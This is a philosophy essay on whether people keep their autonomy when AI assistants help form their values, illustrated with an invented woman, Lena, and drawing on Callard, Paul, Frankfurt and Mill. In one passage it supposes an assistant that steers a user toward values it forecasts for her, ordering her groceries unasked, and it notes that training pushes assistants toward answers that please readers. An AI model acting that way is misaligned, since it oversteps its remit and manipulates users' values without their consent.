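# Outsourcing the formation of personal values to AI, and whether autonomy survives it

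## What it means to hand over the forming of one's values

Personal values are people's lasting views about what matters, such as loyalty to family, success at work or kindness to animals. People take them from parents, teachers, religions, friends and books, and many keep adjusting them through adult life. In the 2020s, people also began to get advice from AI assistants, programs that answer questions and discuss problems in ordinary language. People use these assistants for recipes and letters, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) observe in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that they increasingly also use them for matters they would once have taken to a trusted friend or their own conscience. Some ask what they ought to care about. A person who relies on an AI system to do part or all of the work of forming her values is outsourcing that work, and philosophers have reason to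 ask whether she still governs her own life.

Lena, an invented example, is 30 and unsure how much weight to give her career, her ageing parents and the suffering of farm animals. A promotion would take her to a city four hours from her parents. She eats meat most days and has begun to feel uneasy about it. The AI assistant on her phone could help her with any of this in several quite different ways.

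### Values, preferences and autonomy

A value is a person's lasting view of what matters. It guides many of her choices, and she judges her own wants by it. This definition is fairly close to psychologists' usage. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share, including that they are tied to feelings, hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns one kind of action or object.

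Schwartz also says that people rank their values, that this ranking does much to make them the individuals they are, and that they seldom notice their values influencing them until two conflict. He arranges ten basic values in a circle, with opposed values facing each other. One of the circle's two axes runs from self-enhancement (achievement, power) to self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). Lena's career sits mostly towards self-enhancement, and her parents and the animals towards self-transcendence. She has plenty of values but no settled view of how much each one counts.

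A preference is narrower than a value. It is a liking for one option over another in a particular choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y", which is a comparison that belongs to someone rather than a claim that X is simply better. People can judge their preferences by their values. Lena's preference for chicken over lentils, for example, may express only taste, and she can disapprove of it because of something she values.

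The same entry also distinguishes several kinds of gaps in preferences. A person may have a complete ranking that she has not yet discovered by reflection. There may instead be several ways to fill the gap, with nothing in her present outlook to decide among them, or the options may differ so much in kind that she cannot compare them on any common scale. An AI might help Lena see a ranking she already has, but if she has none, whatever ranking she ends up with is a new one that somebody or something helped to create.

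Value formation is the process by which a person comes to hold, revise or drop values, including lasting changes in their relative weight. Other moral difficulties are easily mistaken for it. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes Flora, who is in a restaurant and cannot decide what to order after her friends have argued about climate change and animal welfare. She might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef out of weakness. She might know what she values but not which dish fits, because she wrongly thinks that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or she might begin to suspect that she has been wrong to rank human welfare so far above animal welfare. Only this last case puts her values in question. The paper concentrates on the difficulty of applying values to a case and leaves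 the other two for later work. This division is sensible because an assistant can correct Flora's mistake about carbon footprints without changing her values.

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from moral autonomy and freedom. Moral autonomy, an idea from Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, while personal autonomy can concern any part of life. Freedom is the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to act on one's desires. For example, Lena is free to move if nobody stops her and she can pay the rent, but whether she moves autonomously depends on where the ambition behind the move came from and how she regards it. Most theories therefore require competence (she can reason, plan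 and control herself) and authenticity (her motives are her own), though they disagree about what authenticity requires.

Autonomy can also be basic or ideal. Basic autonomy is the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and any plausible account has to grant it to most adults who are not ill or oppressed. Ideal autonomy is a life entirely free of distorting influence, which perhaps nobody attains. A person can also be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one matter, as some smokers do with cigarettes. So if Lena lost control over her views about animals, she would not necessarily have lost control of her life.

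Forming one's values is part of governing oneself, not just a preparation for it. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) adopt a definition of self-government that includes developing one's own sense of what matters, as well as deciding by it. The opposite of self-government is heteronomy, or being governed by something other than oneself. Kant counted blind obedience to tradition or authority as heteronomy.

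### Tasks, decisions and values

Delegating a task means having someone else do work whose purpose one has already decided. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, treats using AI for such work as a new version of an old habit, such as leaving one's tax return to an accountant. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, he adds that some tasks seem to require one's own involvement, and that a best man who pays someone else to write his speech shows disrespect, however good the speech. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should pass work to one another and to people, defines delegation as also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear limits on both.

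*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of where people want those limits. Its survey covered 45 possible uses of an AI agent in nine areas of life, and the 289 respondents were US adults who had used AI before. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or work, and those who expected to lose personal fulfilment wanted less automation. In their written answers, many were content for the AI to do most of the work as long as a person had the final say. The paper opens with an imagined user, Maya, who approves a cheaper flight and a reply to her landlord with a tap, but hesitates when the same agent offers to turn her notes into a full entry in her therapy journal. Writing the entry may be how Maya finds out what she thinks, in which case having the agent write it would defeat the journal's purpose.

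Delegating a decision means letting someone else's answer settle what one does. By Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's definition, a person delegates to an AI when she adopts its recommendation, interpretation or framing in an important decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of her own. Asking for background information doesn't necessarily count. If Lena asks an AI whether to take a promotion and accepts because it said yes, she has delegated the decision. It is uncertain how many people do this, because most of the studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review measure willingness or reported use.

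*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, a Tech Policy Press essay that draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on how the choice is structured and which values are at stake, not on how high the stakes are or how personal the decision is. Lena's promotion fits this account. If she had already settled how much weight to give her parents, an assistant could compare salaries and train times and tell her which option serves her better. She has not, so to answer with a confident yes, the assistant would have to supply that weighting itself.

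Delegating the formation of values, unlike delegating a task or a choice, affects the standard by which a person would check the result. If the assistant books the wrong train, Lena can see the mistake on the ticket. If it recommends the wrong job, she can come to regret the job, because she still has her own view of a good life. But if the assistant has shaped that view too, her later satisfaction is weak evidence that things went well, because she is judging by a standard that came from the same source as the advice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Autonomy by Design*. They argue that a programmer who forgets how to code without AI may have lost little if the joint work improves, but that losing control over one's values is much more serious because it is harder to notice and repair.

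The line is not always sharp in practice. If an assistant plans Lena's meals for two years and never includes meat, she may come to care about hens without ever having considered the matter, even though nobody asked the assistant what she should value. Buijsman and colleagues think unnoticed shifts like this can build up over many small decisions, and they describe the evidence so far as emerging.

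### Four degrees of delegation

An AI can take part in forming a person's values to four degrees, which differ mainly in how much of the weighing the person still does.

1. The AI supplies facts and arguments: Lena asks how laying hens live and what philosophers have argued for and against eating meat, and draws her own conclusion.
2. The AI questions the person and reflects her values back to her: the assistant asks Lena what she would regret about moving away, and points out that her answers keep returning to her father's health.
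3. The AI gives a verdict on what to value and the person believes it: Lena reads that her parents should matter more to her than her career, and from then on she holds that they should, without grasping why.
4. The AI works out what the person would come to value, and acts on it or steers her there: the assistant forecasts that Lena would, with more knowledge and reflection, care a great deal about farm animals, and begins to order her groceries accordingly.

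Philosophers have proposed systems for much of this range. O'Neill and colleagues survey assistants that collect arguments on both sides, a "Socratic" assistant that tests a user's beliefs in dialogue, and one that looks for patterns in a user's judgements to identify the principles behind them. O'Neill and colleagues also allow for systems that give advice about what to value. To give personal help, a system would need some picture of the user's outlook. It could build one from questionnaires or her feedback on its suggestions. It could also use her past choices or those of similar people, which would require no deliberate answer from her.

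The fourth degree has a close parallel in medicine. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studies AI agents for advance care planning, in which people set out how they want doctors to treat them if they become unable to speak for themselves. Such an agent would have a lot of authority, but it would be supposed to represent values the patient already holds when she cannot express them herself. Lena's grocery order is different because it rests on values she does not hold yet and might never have come to hold without the order.

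One conversation can pass through several degrees of handing over, and the assistant has some influence even at the lowest. An answer about hens has to leave most things out, and the choice of what to include can favour one side. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people who treat an assistant's output as neutral information may take in values that came from its training and its maker's choices. In one part of that training, developers take a language model that has learned from large amounts of text, have people rate or compare its answers, and adjust it to give more of the kind that raters prefer. A chat assistant therefore comes to favour answers that people like when they read them, which may not be true or serve the reader best.

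### The dilemma

Outside influence on a person's values is not enough to destroy her autonomy, so it cannot by itself justify an objection to all four degrees. Lena's parents taught her a sense of duty towards them long before she could assess it, and her ambition comes partly from a school that handed out prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that no one can govern herself without being subject to influences that do not derive from her own authority. A few philosophers hold that causes beyond our control always undermine self-government. On that view, Lena's upbringing had already undermined her autonomy, so an AI adviser would take nothing more from her. The view is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that most adults count as autonomous.

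Yet it is hard to believe that a person can be autonomous no matter where her values came from. Suppose Lena had got all her values from a machine, along with her sense of when a value needs questioning. She acts on them consistently and feels no conflict. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a person whose indoctrination during her education left her unable to question her own attitudes. It reports the intuition that her "programmers" (a word that would be close to literal in Lena's case) govern her, and that she does not govern herself.

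It isn't obvious that agreeing to the arrangement preserves her autonomy. A person who follows advice is in a sense still in charge, since she has judged that she should follow it. But philosophers disagree about whether someone who freely chooses to live under another's command remains autonomous. Some say she does not, however voluntary the choice, though a nun or a soldier might reasonably object. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy, worry that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of.

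So the defender of autonomy needs to find a difference between what Lena's parents did and what the machine does in the imagined case. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest some possible differences. People who rely on doctors, lawyers or advisers hand over only part of a judgement, can contest the result, and can hold someone accountable for it. Reliance on a language model may be total, and the user may have no way to inspect the reasoning and nobody to hold responsible. These differences are real, but they don't always separate humans from machines. A strict sect can supply nearly all of a child's values and punish every question, while an assistant that sets out three views of filial duty and asks Lena which of them she finds convincing leaves her to do most of the thinking. If so, the involvement of an AI settles very little by itself, and it matters more how much the AI supplied and whether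 Lena could still have rejected it.

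## How people acquire values, and whether they should be free to do so at their own pace

We can better judge how much of Lena's value formation an AI could take over if we know what people do for themselves when they come to care about something new. Sometimes they make no effort, as when Lena acquired her sense of duty towards her parents. But adults also set out to change what they care about. They convert to a religion, learn to enjoy opera or work at becoming more patient, and this can take years. It isn't obvious how anyone manages it, because a person deciding to change her values has to decide by the ones she already has.

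### The paradox of self-creation

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, which includes what they value. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would therefore have to be responsible for how they are, which would require having chosen to be that way. But a reasoned choice requires principles to choose by, such as preferences or ideals. They would have to have chosen those principles too, using earlier ones, and so on without end. Chance would not make them responsible either, since people are no more responsible for random events in their heads than for their upbringing.

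Strawson means a very demanding kind of responsibility, one that would at least make sense of eternal punishment in hell. He accepts that people can change themselves, and denies only that this could make them ultimately responsible for how they turn out. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman replies that Strawson cannot simply rely on the idea that responsibility requires self-creation, because common sense partly supports and partly contradicts it. In any case, personal autonomy doesn't require ultimate responsibility.

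The argument is harder to set aside when it concerns values. Agnes Callard (2018) presents this version as a dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person has only worked out what she was already committed to and has made nothing new. If it does not follow, it must have reached her by accident or through outside influence, so the change in her was not her own doing.

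Suppose Lena already values kindness, reads about how laying hens live and concludes that she should be kind to hens too. By Callard's standard, she has only applied an old value to a new case, without acquiring a new one. Now suppose she had always despised concern for animals as sentimental. Noticing that kindness requires such concern would not explain why she changed her mind, because she could equally have decided to care less about kindness. If she valued kindness more than she disliked sentimentality, the change followed from her old values. If nothing in her outlook settled the matter, she chose on a whim, and the result is hardly her own achievement.

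Callard accepts that working out the consequences of a value can take years and leave a person very different. But this doesn't explain how Lena came to value kindness in the first place. Looking for the explanation earlier in her life doesn't solve the problem, because the younger she was, the less able she was to create anything, all the way back to infancy.

Two familiar accounts of self-change do not solve the problem. According to one, people shape themselves by stepping back from their desires and approving or disapproving of them. Callard agrees that people do this, but argues that they have to use the values they already have. At most, reflection can convince someone that she ought to value something. For example, a woman might decide that her feminism commits her to caring about a form of political activism she is indifferent to. She may remain indifferent, because valuing involves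 feeling and motivation as well as belief, and judging that you ought to feel something does not usually produce the feeling. So an AI could give Lena a sound argument that she ought to care about hens, and she could accept every step of it in an evening without coming to care about them.

The other account is that people cultivate themselves, as when someone joins a gym hoping to come to like exercise. But she joins because she already values health. Callard discusses a banker, described by the philosopher Jean Hampton, who had wanted to be a clown since his teens. He gave in to his parents and went to MIT and then Wall Street, before leaving for clown school. Leaving took some courage, but he had little to learn about what he wanted. Lena cannot reclaim her priorities as he did, because she has never had a settled view of how important her career, her parents and the animals are relative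 to one another.

### Learning to care

Callard's solution drops the assumption that the earlier self has to supply the standard. She accepts that the standards of the earlier and later selves must be connected, or the change is random, and that the later self must have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values, or nothing is new. These requirements conflict only if the later self's standards have to depend on the earlier self's, and Callard thinks the dependence can run the other way. A person can try to live up to someone she has not yet become and judge her present efforts by how well they help her become that person. Callard calls this aspiration, and one of her main examples is a student learning to love classical music.

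The student starts with a partial grasp of the value. She may have gone to a concert by chance and sensed that other people heard something in it that she mostly did not, though she couldn't say what it was. Callard gives the similar case of someone who ends up in Osaka for unrelated reasons and becomes interested in the food there. Chance can explain the initial interest, but Callard thinks it cannot explain the years of effort that turn that interest into a passion.

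Next, the student signs up for a class, and her reason is hard to state. If she said she wanted a good grade, she would sound like a classmate who cares nothing for music, but unlike him, she would refuse a shortcut that got her the grade and taught her nothing. If she said she loved music, she would be exaggerating. Paul Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes Callard's answer that the student acts on a single reason with two faces. One appeals to the person she is now, and the other reflects the motives of the person she is trying to become. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning anticipatory.

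The student then begins to practice. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a film instead. She works for her teacher's approval, and pinches herself to stay awake. A person who loved music would do none of this in order to listen. Pinching oneself through a symphony normally shows that one does not appreciate it, and it counts as a response to music here only because the student is trying to reach the point where she can listen without pinching herself.

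If all goes well, she ends up with a fuller grasp of music's value. She hears the difference between two performances of a piece, subscribes for the season and is disappointed when she has to miss a concert. Looking back, she can say that this was what she wanted, though she could not have described it at the time. She can fully justify those first evenings only now. On Callard's account, the student's earlier desires caused everything she did, and her later self only provides the standard for judging whether those desires were on the right track, so the future does not cause the past.

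Callard compares the self to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, an image she takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. They can never stand outside it, but they don't have to replace each plank with a similar one, so a rowing boat could gradually become a much larger ship.

Other people matter more to this student than to Hampton's banker, because she needs help to understand what she wants as well as to get it. She still has to learn for herself what is good about music, since that is her whole project, whereas a patient already knows that she wants to be cured and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. Callard compares the student to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who leans on a helper less and less. If Callard is right, a mentor, human or artificial, can help with nearly every stage of value formation but cannot do all of it for the learner.

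Lena's unease about meat could be such a beginning. Suppose she starts helping at a hen rescue on Saturdays, at first mainly because a friend drives there and the lunch is good. She cooks without meat on weekdays but sometimes lapses. She learns to tell a frightened hen from a curious one. After a year she finds that she minds when one of the birds is ill, though no argument had ever made her care. She might instead have concluded from the same work that hens do well enough with a decent farmer, or that she does not much care about them.

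### What the critics dispute

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Ben Wolfson (2024) objects that Callard's student doesn't seem to want to listen to music. She believes that music is valuable, but she feels guilty for not enjoying it and has to bribe herself with chocolate. People who are falling in love don't usually have to fight boredom. To Wolfson, her motive looks like wounded vanity. He says he has taken up projects in that spirit himself and sometimes realised halfway through that he didn't care about them. He prefers an idea that the classicist Myles Burnyeat found in Aristotle, that a person learns in the full sense that skiing is enjoyable by skiing and coming to enjoy it.

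Wolfson also argues that Callard's explanation loses the student's partial grasp of music. Callard replaces it with a reason the student has now, such as the grade, and another she will have only later, when she understands music, but neither is a partial understanding. If the student does partly understand, she can easily explain herself. She can say that music interests her, that she has been curious ever since she heard a certain piece, or that other people seem to get more out of it than she does. These are a learner's reasons, and she need not find them puzzling or inadequate.

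Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his own experience of running. He used to detest it, though he liked the challenge, being outdoors and clearing his head. He kept at it, hoping he would learn to enjoy it. Running became easier, he began to notice things he had missed, such as a sense of control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved it for itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. He sees no need for a special, two-sided kind of reason to explain this. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him and also wants to win, and together these wishes give him an ordinary reason to look for strong but beatable opponents. It is also common to have only a rough idea of one's goal, as people often do when they argue with a friend.

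The critics seem right to doubt that a special kind of reason is needed. If curiosity explains why the student enrolled, it is hard to see what the second face adds. A reviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine thinks Callard's framework is needed because standard accounts treat a change of values as something that merely happens to a person, even if she did something to bring it about. But Katsafanas's running is a counterexample, because he worked at the change for a long time and ordinary reasons are enough to explain each stage.

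This dispute matters less for delegation than it might seem to, because everyone in it describes a person who comes to care about something by doing it and noticing what it is like. Wolfson differs on how this begins. He insists that the first push comes from outside, since nobody can decide to be struck by a piece of music, and he thinks this makes aspiration less of a solo achievement than Callard suggests. If so, an assistant that got Lena interested in hens by recommending a good film would be doing roughly what the concert did for the student. After that, Wolfson's account is, if anything, stricter than Callard's, because it requires interest and pleasure that nobody else can feel for her.

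### Values that no one can assess beforehand

Callard's student can sample music before she commits herself to it. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, begins with the choice of whether to let Dracula turn you into a vampire, which you cannot try beforehand. You have talked to his minions, who think you should do it, but their enthusiasm is poor evidence if it comes from being his minions.

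The story is meant to challenge decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. According to its main version, a person should assign a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Paul told The Good Men Project in an interview that this works well for choosing an ice cream flavour. But it requires the person to have values to assign. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2015) argues that people facing dramatically new experiences can know very little about what their future will be like for them, and she applies this to starting a family and choosing a career. The experience may also change a person's values, so even if they correctly forecast how they will feel, they must still decide whether to go by the values they have now or the ones they would have later.

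The John Templeton Foundation describes an ongoing project on how far this is true of parenthood, in which Paul and her colleague Xie survey expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to know whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise, however well they had prepared. The surveys could show how common this feeling is, but people can have it and be wrong.

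Transformation can be gradual, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, which gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them does not transform anyone, and dinner is only a small step from coffee. Wolfson distinguishes experiences that a person can leave from those she cannot. Someone who dislikes her music class can drop it after three weeks, and someone who has tried babysitting can go home, but a parent who finds that parenthood does not suit her is still a parent. Lena could spend a month living near her parents before turning down the promotion. She would learn something from it, but not what it is like to have given up the job.

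The values a person holds after such an experience are not necessarily better than the ones they held before. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war leaves some people kinder and others harsher and more callous. This is also a problem for Callard's idea that the later self sets the standard, because a man who has become callous may well approve of the change. According to Wolfson, Callard responds that nobody can aspire to become a mobster, since there is no real value there to learn about. But if that is right, the later self's approval is not enough, and someone has to judge independently whether the new value is worth having.

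### What a quick result would leave out

Suppose a drug could give Lena overnight the same concern for animals that several years of Saturdays would have given her. What would she lose by taking it?

If she took the drug, she would lose her chances to stop. At the hen rescue she can decide in any week that this is not for her, as Wolfson's music student may after giving the class a fair try, and she decides with most of her old outlook intact. After the drug, she could assess the change only as someone who already has the new value. The slow route has a milder form of this problem, because her outlook shifts a little every month, but she can at least compare each month with the last.

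Lena would also miss out on working out how the new value fits with her others. Callard emphasises that people often give something up when they acquire a value. Someone who has built her identity around being free of children may be right that her life has a lot of good in it, and if she had a child she would be trading that life for something she only dimly understands. If Lena's family eats roast chicken every Sunday, a year of awkward lunches would teach her how much the ritual means to her and to her father, and she might reach a compromise nobody would have predicted. The drug has to fix in advance how strongly she cares about hens, so its designer would have decided how much they matter compared with her father's feelings.

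Valuing something takes a good deal of skill. A music lover, for example, can tell a fine performance from a dull one. A drug that supplied only enthusiasm would make a person respond just as strongly to bad performances as to good ones. A better drug might also supply the skill, and even memories of concerts she never attended, but she would still have played no part in bringing the change about. Callard would consider that decisive, because on her view the value would not be the person's own work. Strawson would answer that the capacity for work also comes from heredity and early experience. He may be right, but people who accept his point still distinguish learning something, such as a language, from undergoing a change they did nothing to bring about, such as waking up with a foreign accent.

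None of this shows that acquiring a value must take a minimum amount of time. Wolfson mentions parents who say they changed the moment they met their newborn, and few people would conclude that their love is not really theirs. If a mind could go through the concerts, the boredom and the second thoughts in an afternoon, nothing in Callard's account implies that its love of music would be less its own. Much of the slowness therefore comes from the limits of human minds, whose habits and feelings take a lot of repetition to change.

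But some of the slowness comes from having to wait for experience. Lena cannot find out what it is like to look after her father through a winter until she has done it. She cannot learn whether her concern for hens will survive a stressful job until she has had the job for a while. Thinking faster would not help her, because the events that would teach her have not happened yet, and the other people in them live at the usual speed. A simulation might replace some of this experience, but only to the extent that someone already knew how her father would behave. So it seems worth protecting the process of trying something, noticing what it is like and reconsidering, however long that takes for a particular person and value.

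### The case for a freedom of pace

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, even when they felt certain, so they are probably wrong about some of it now. They still have to act on their best current view, but they should also protect an area in which people can keep changing their minds. Mill's argument was specifically about free speech, and later commentators have extended it to how people live, so that a person should be able to revise her plans as well as her opinions. For Lena, this would mean that neither her family nor a software company should be able to permanently fix her view of animals at age 30.

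This does not yet show that people should be free to acquire values at their own pace. A further reason is that people who are rushed to a conclusion have less chance to notice that it is mistaken. If an assistant brought ten million users round to the same view of animals within a month, and the view was wrong, few people would still be thinking about it and might object. Fewer people would also come to value something that nobody around them valued. Katsafanas observes that Callard's learners always have models to copy, but the first person to hold a value has nobody to copy it from.

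But past moral error can also be a reason to change quickly. If Lena's present view of animals is also mistaken, she will keep acting on it for as long as she takes to reconsider it. Mill's argument therefore better supports keeping change possible than keeping it slow.

Stopping people from changing their values can wrong them too. A society that systematically or arbitrarily kept its members away from pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, even if it kept them comfortable. The political philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as protection from arbitrary power, and the power to keep other people's values fixed is arbitrary if nobody can hold its holders to account. For Charles Taylor, freedom depends partly on how far a person has determined the shape of her own life. Fairness also supports the freedom to change one's values. If Lena wants room to revise her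 own values, she cannot consistently refuse it to others. And if people had to choose their society's rules without knowing their place in it, as John Rawls imagined, they would want that room wherever they ended up. These arguments apply only to legitimate changes, meaning those that come about in a way that respects the person's self-determination. Determining which changes are legitimate requires a separate account.

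An assistant could obstruct such changes without forbidding anything. If it planned Lena's weekends based on what she had enjoyed the year before, she might never visit the hen rescue. Taken far enough, this would become value lock-in, where a system keeps steering people back to their earlier values.

1000-Word Philosophy leaves open whether it is wrong to cause another person's transformative experience or to try to prevent one. A freedom to acquire values at one's own pace would create a presumption against both, at least among adults, because someone else would be deciding the timing of a change that the person has to live with. It can only be a presumption, because a friend who persuades Lena to come along one Saturday has done nothing wrong, even if the outing leads to a large change in her.

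This freedom also would not protect Lena from criticism. Callard thinks learners cannot judge their own progress with confidence and have to rely on other people's assessments. In a passage Wolfson quotes, Callard accepts that at some point it becomes fitting for someone, though perhaps not just anyone, to tell a learner to try harder or give up. Lena's friend can therefore point out that Lena has been "thinking about" meat for six years.

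### The price of patience

The most obvious harm of forming values slowly is to others. If Lena eats the equivalent of one chicken a fortnight, she will eat 78 during three years of unhurried reflection, and those chickens gain nothing from it. Human history includes worse cases. A slave owner who was sincerely and gradually coming to see that slavery was wrong had no right to expect the people he owned to wait. Rawls's test also gives a less generous result here. People who might turn out to be the slave would not give the owner much time, and the same would be true of Lena if they might turn out to be the chicken.

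Competition could also make a slow pace hard to maintain. If AI systems, and people who leave their thinking to them, can survey the arguments on a moral question and settle on a position within hours, those who need years may find that others have already made the decisions. Lena's employer might take on a meat producer as a client before she knows whether she objects. This is a practical reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that the faster parties are right. A rapid survey of arguments produces judgements about what one ought to value, which on Callard's view fall short of valuing it. The pressure might even be a reason to protect slower people. When workers can keep their jobs only by working longer than their colleagues, a legal limit on hours helps all of them, which no worker could do alone. The equivalent for moral thinking is less clear, though waiting periods before major votes may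 be a modest example.

Perhaps no one has a pace of her own to begin with. Strawson argues that heredity and experience determine both how a person is moved to change herself and how far she succeeds. Lena's slowness about meat probably owes something to supermarkets, advertising and her father's Sunday roast. Callard herself notes that learners are drawn away by everyday temptations such as television, alcohol and naps, and that they get messages from other people that a certain kind of value is not for them. Keeping an AI out of Lena's deliberations would leave all these influences in place, including those from people who want to sell her meat.

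This is a good objection to any freedom that consists in being left alone, but a weaker one to the freedom to adjust one's pace, whatever first set it. Lena can notice that she has been putting the question off, ask someone to help her get on with it, and tell them to stop if it becomes too much. A person who hires a running coach still controls her training, though she would lose that control if the coach secretly drugged her.

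### Holding a value and acting on it

Separating what a person values from what she does resolves some of the conflict. Mill makes a similar distinction in *On Liberty*, where he would let society restrict conduct that harms others but leave people free in their thoughts and feelings. A parliament could ban cages for laying hens next month. Lena's eggs would cost more, and she might think the ban was silly, but the law would not require her to care about hens. Similarly, a driver has to obey the speed limit now but can take as long as he likes to develop a real concern for pedestrians.

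The division is blurred, because people learn to value things partly by acting. A student who was not allowed to go to concerts could hardly learn to love them. So the freedom to form values has to include some freedom to try things, do them badly and give them up. When the consequences fall mostly on Lena, as with a dull Saturday or a move she comes to regret, there is a strong case for letting her take her time. The case weakens as the harm to others grows. For example, she could not reasonably defend eating 78 chickens as a way of learning to care about them.

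Her case is complicated because she is unsure whether harm to chickens counts in the way that harm to people does. Whoever draws the line between her own affairs and harm to others has to answer that question for her, at least for legal purposes, and by Mill's reasoning they might get it wrong. That is a reason to keep such laws open to revision, but not much of a reason to wait until everyone agrees, because waiting also favours one of the answers.

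People can also act before they have settled their values. Lena might give up chicken now because she thinks there is a fair chance that eating it is wrong, even though she still feels little for chickens. Her father may need her this winter, before she has worked out how much weight to give her career. She will have to do something in either case, and she can act decently on a provisional view while she keeps finding out what she cares about. An assistant could help a good deal with the provisional decision, for instance by setting out what she might regret about each choice, without her having to take its word for what matters.

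In the meantime, other people can reasonably ask her to look into the question properly, perhaps by spending a day on a poultry farm, and to stop using her uncertainty as an excuse if she has made no effort to reduce it. But asking her to care about hens by a certain date would be unreasonable, because she cannot simply decide to care.

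## When a change of values is a person's own

A freedom to change one's values at one's own pace covers only legitimate changes, so its defenders need a way to identify them. Since the 1970s, philosophers have worked on the closely related problem of what makes a desire or value a person's own and not merely something that operates in her. Some of their tests depend only on her present state of mind. Others depend on how she came to be in it, how well she responds to reasons, or how other people treat her. Suppose that a year from now Lena cares a great deal about hens, and that her AI assistant contributed to this. The tests mostly give the same result if the assistant only informed or questioned her, but different results if it largely formed the value for her.

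### Endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire. A craving for roast chicken is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He calls a creature without such volitions a wanton.

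Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving. When he does act on it, he can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict approves of his addiction. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt thought the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

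Philosophers have turned these ideas into a test of autonomy. A desire or value is a person's own if she endorses it, meaning that, on reflection, she approves of having it. The test works well for compulsion. If Lena has decided to give up chicken and finds herself queueing for a chicken kebab at midnight, she has the craving but doesn't endorse it, so by this test it isn't her own.

Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view in the 1970s, adding that the person's reflection must be free of manipulation, a condition he called procedural independence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he put less weight on approving of particular desires and more on the capacity to examine them and then accept or try to change them. On this later version, Lena need not have examined her concern for hens, as long as she was able to.

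It is unclear what endorsing something involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy distinguishes acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself from approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak, because an addict can acknowledge his addiction. But approval seems too strong, because people have many authentic traits that they don't much like. If Lena is short with her father on the phone, she owes him an apology even though she disapproves of her impatience.

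The approval also needs checking. Suppose Lena approves of her concern for hens because she wants her friends to admire her. That wish might come from flattery, in which case her approval would prove little. She could ask whether she approves of the wish, but then she would have to check that approval too, and so on. This regress resembles the one in Strawson's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop it by appealing first to a person's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" when they move her. Gary Watson appealed to a person's judgements of what is worth doing rather than to her higher-order desires. Sarah Buss objects that theories of endorsement still lead to a vicious regress, and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the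 Platonic Model*, defends Watson's version against her.

Even if one of these replies stops the regress, someone else could still supply the endorsement along with the value. A system that could make Lena care about hens overnight might also make her feel satisfied with caring about them and judge that they deserve it. She would then pass Frankfurt's version of the test, which doesn't depend on where a person's higher-order attitudes came from. Dworkin could object that the system had manipulated her reflection, but to show this he would have to look at her past.

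### The history of the value

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has a well-known thought experiment about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on her new outlook and wholeheartedly approves of it. Her values now match Ann's, so if Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, the difference must lie in how they acquired it.

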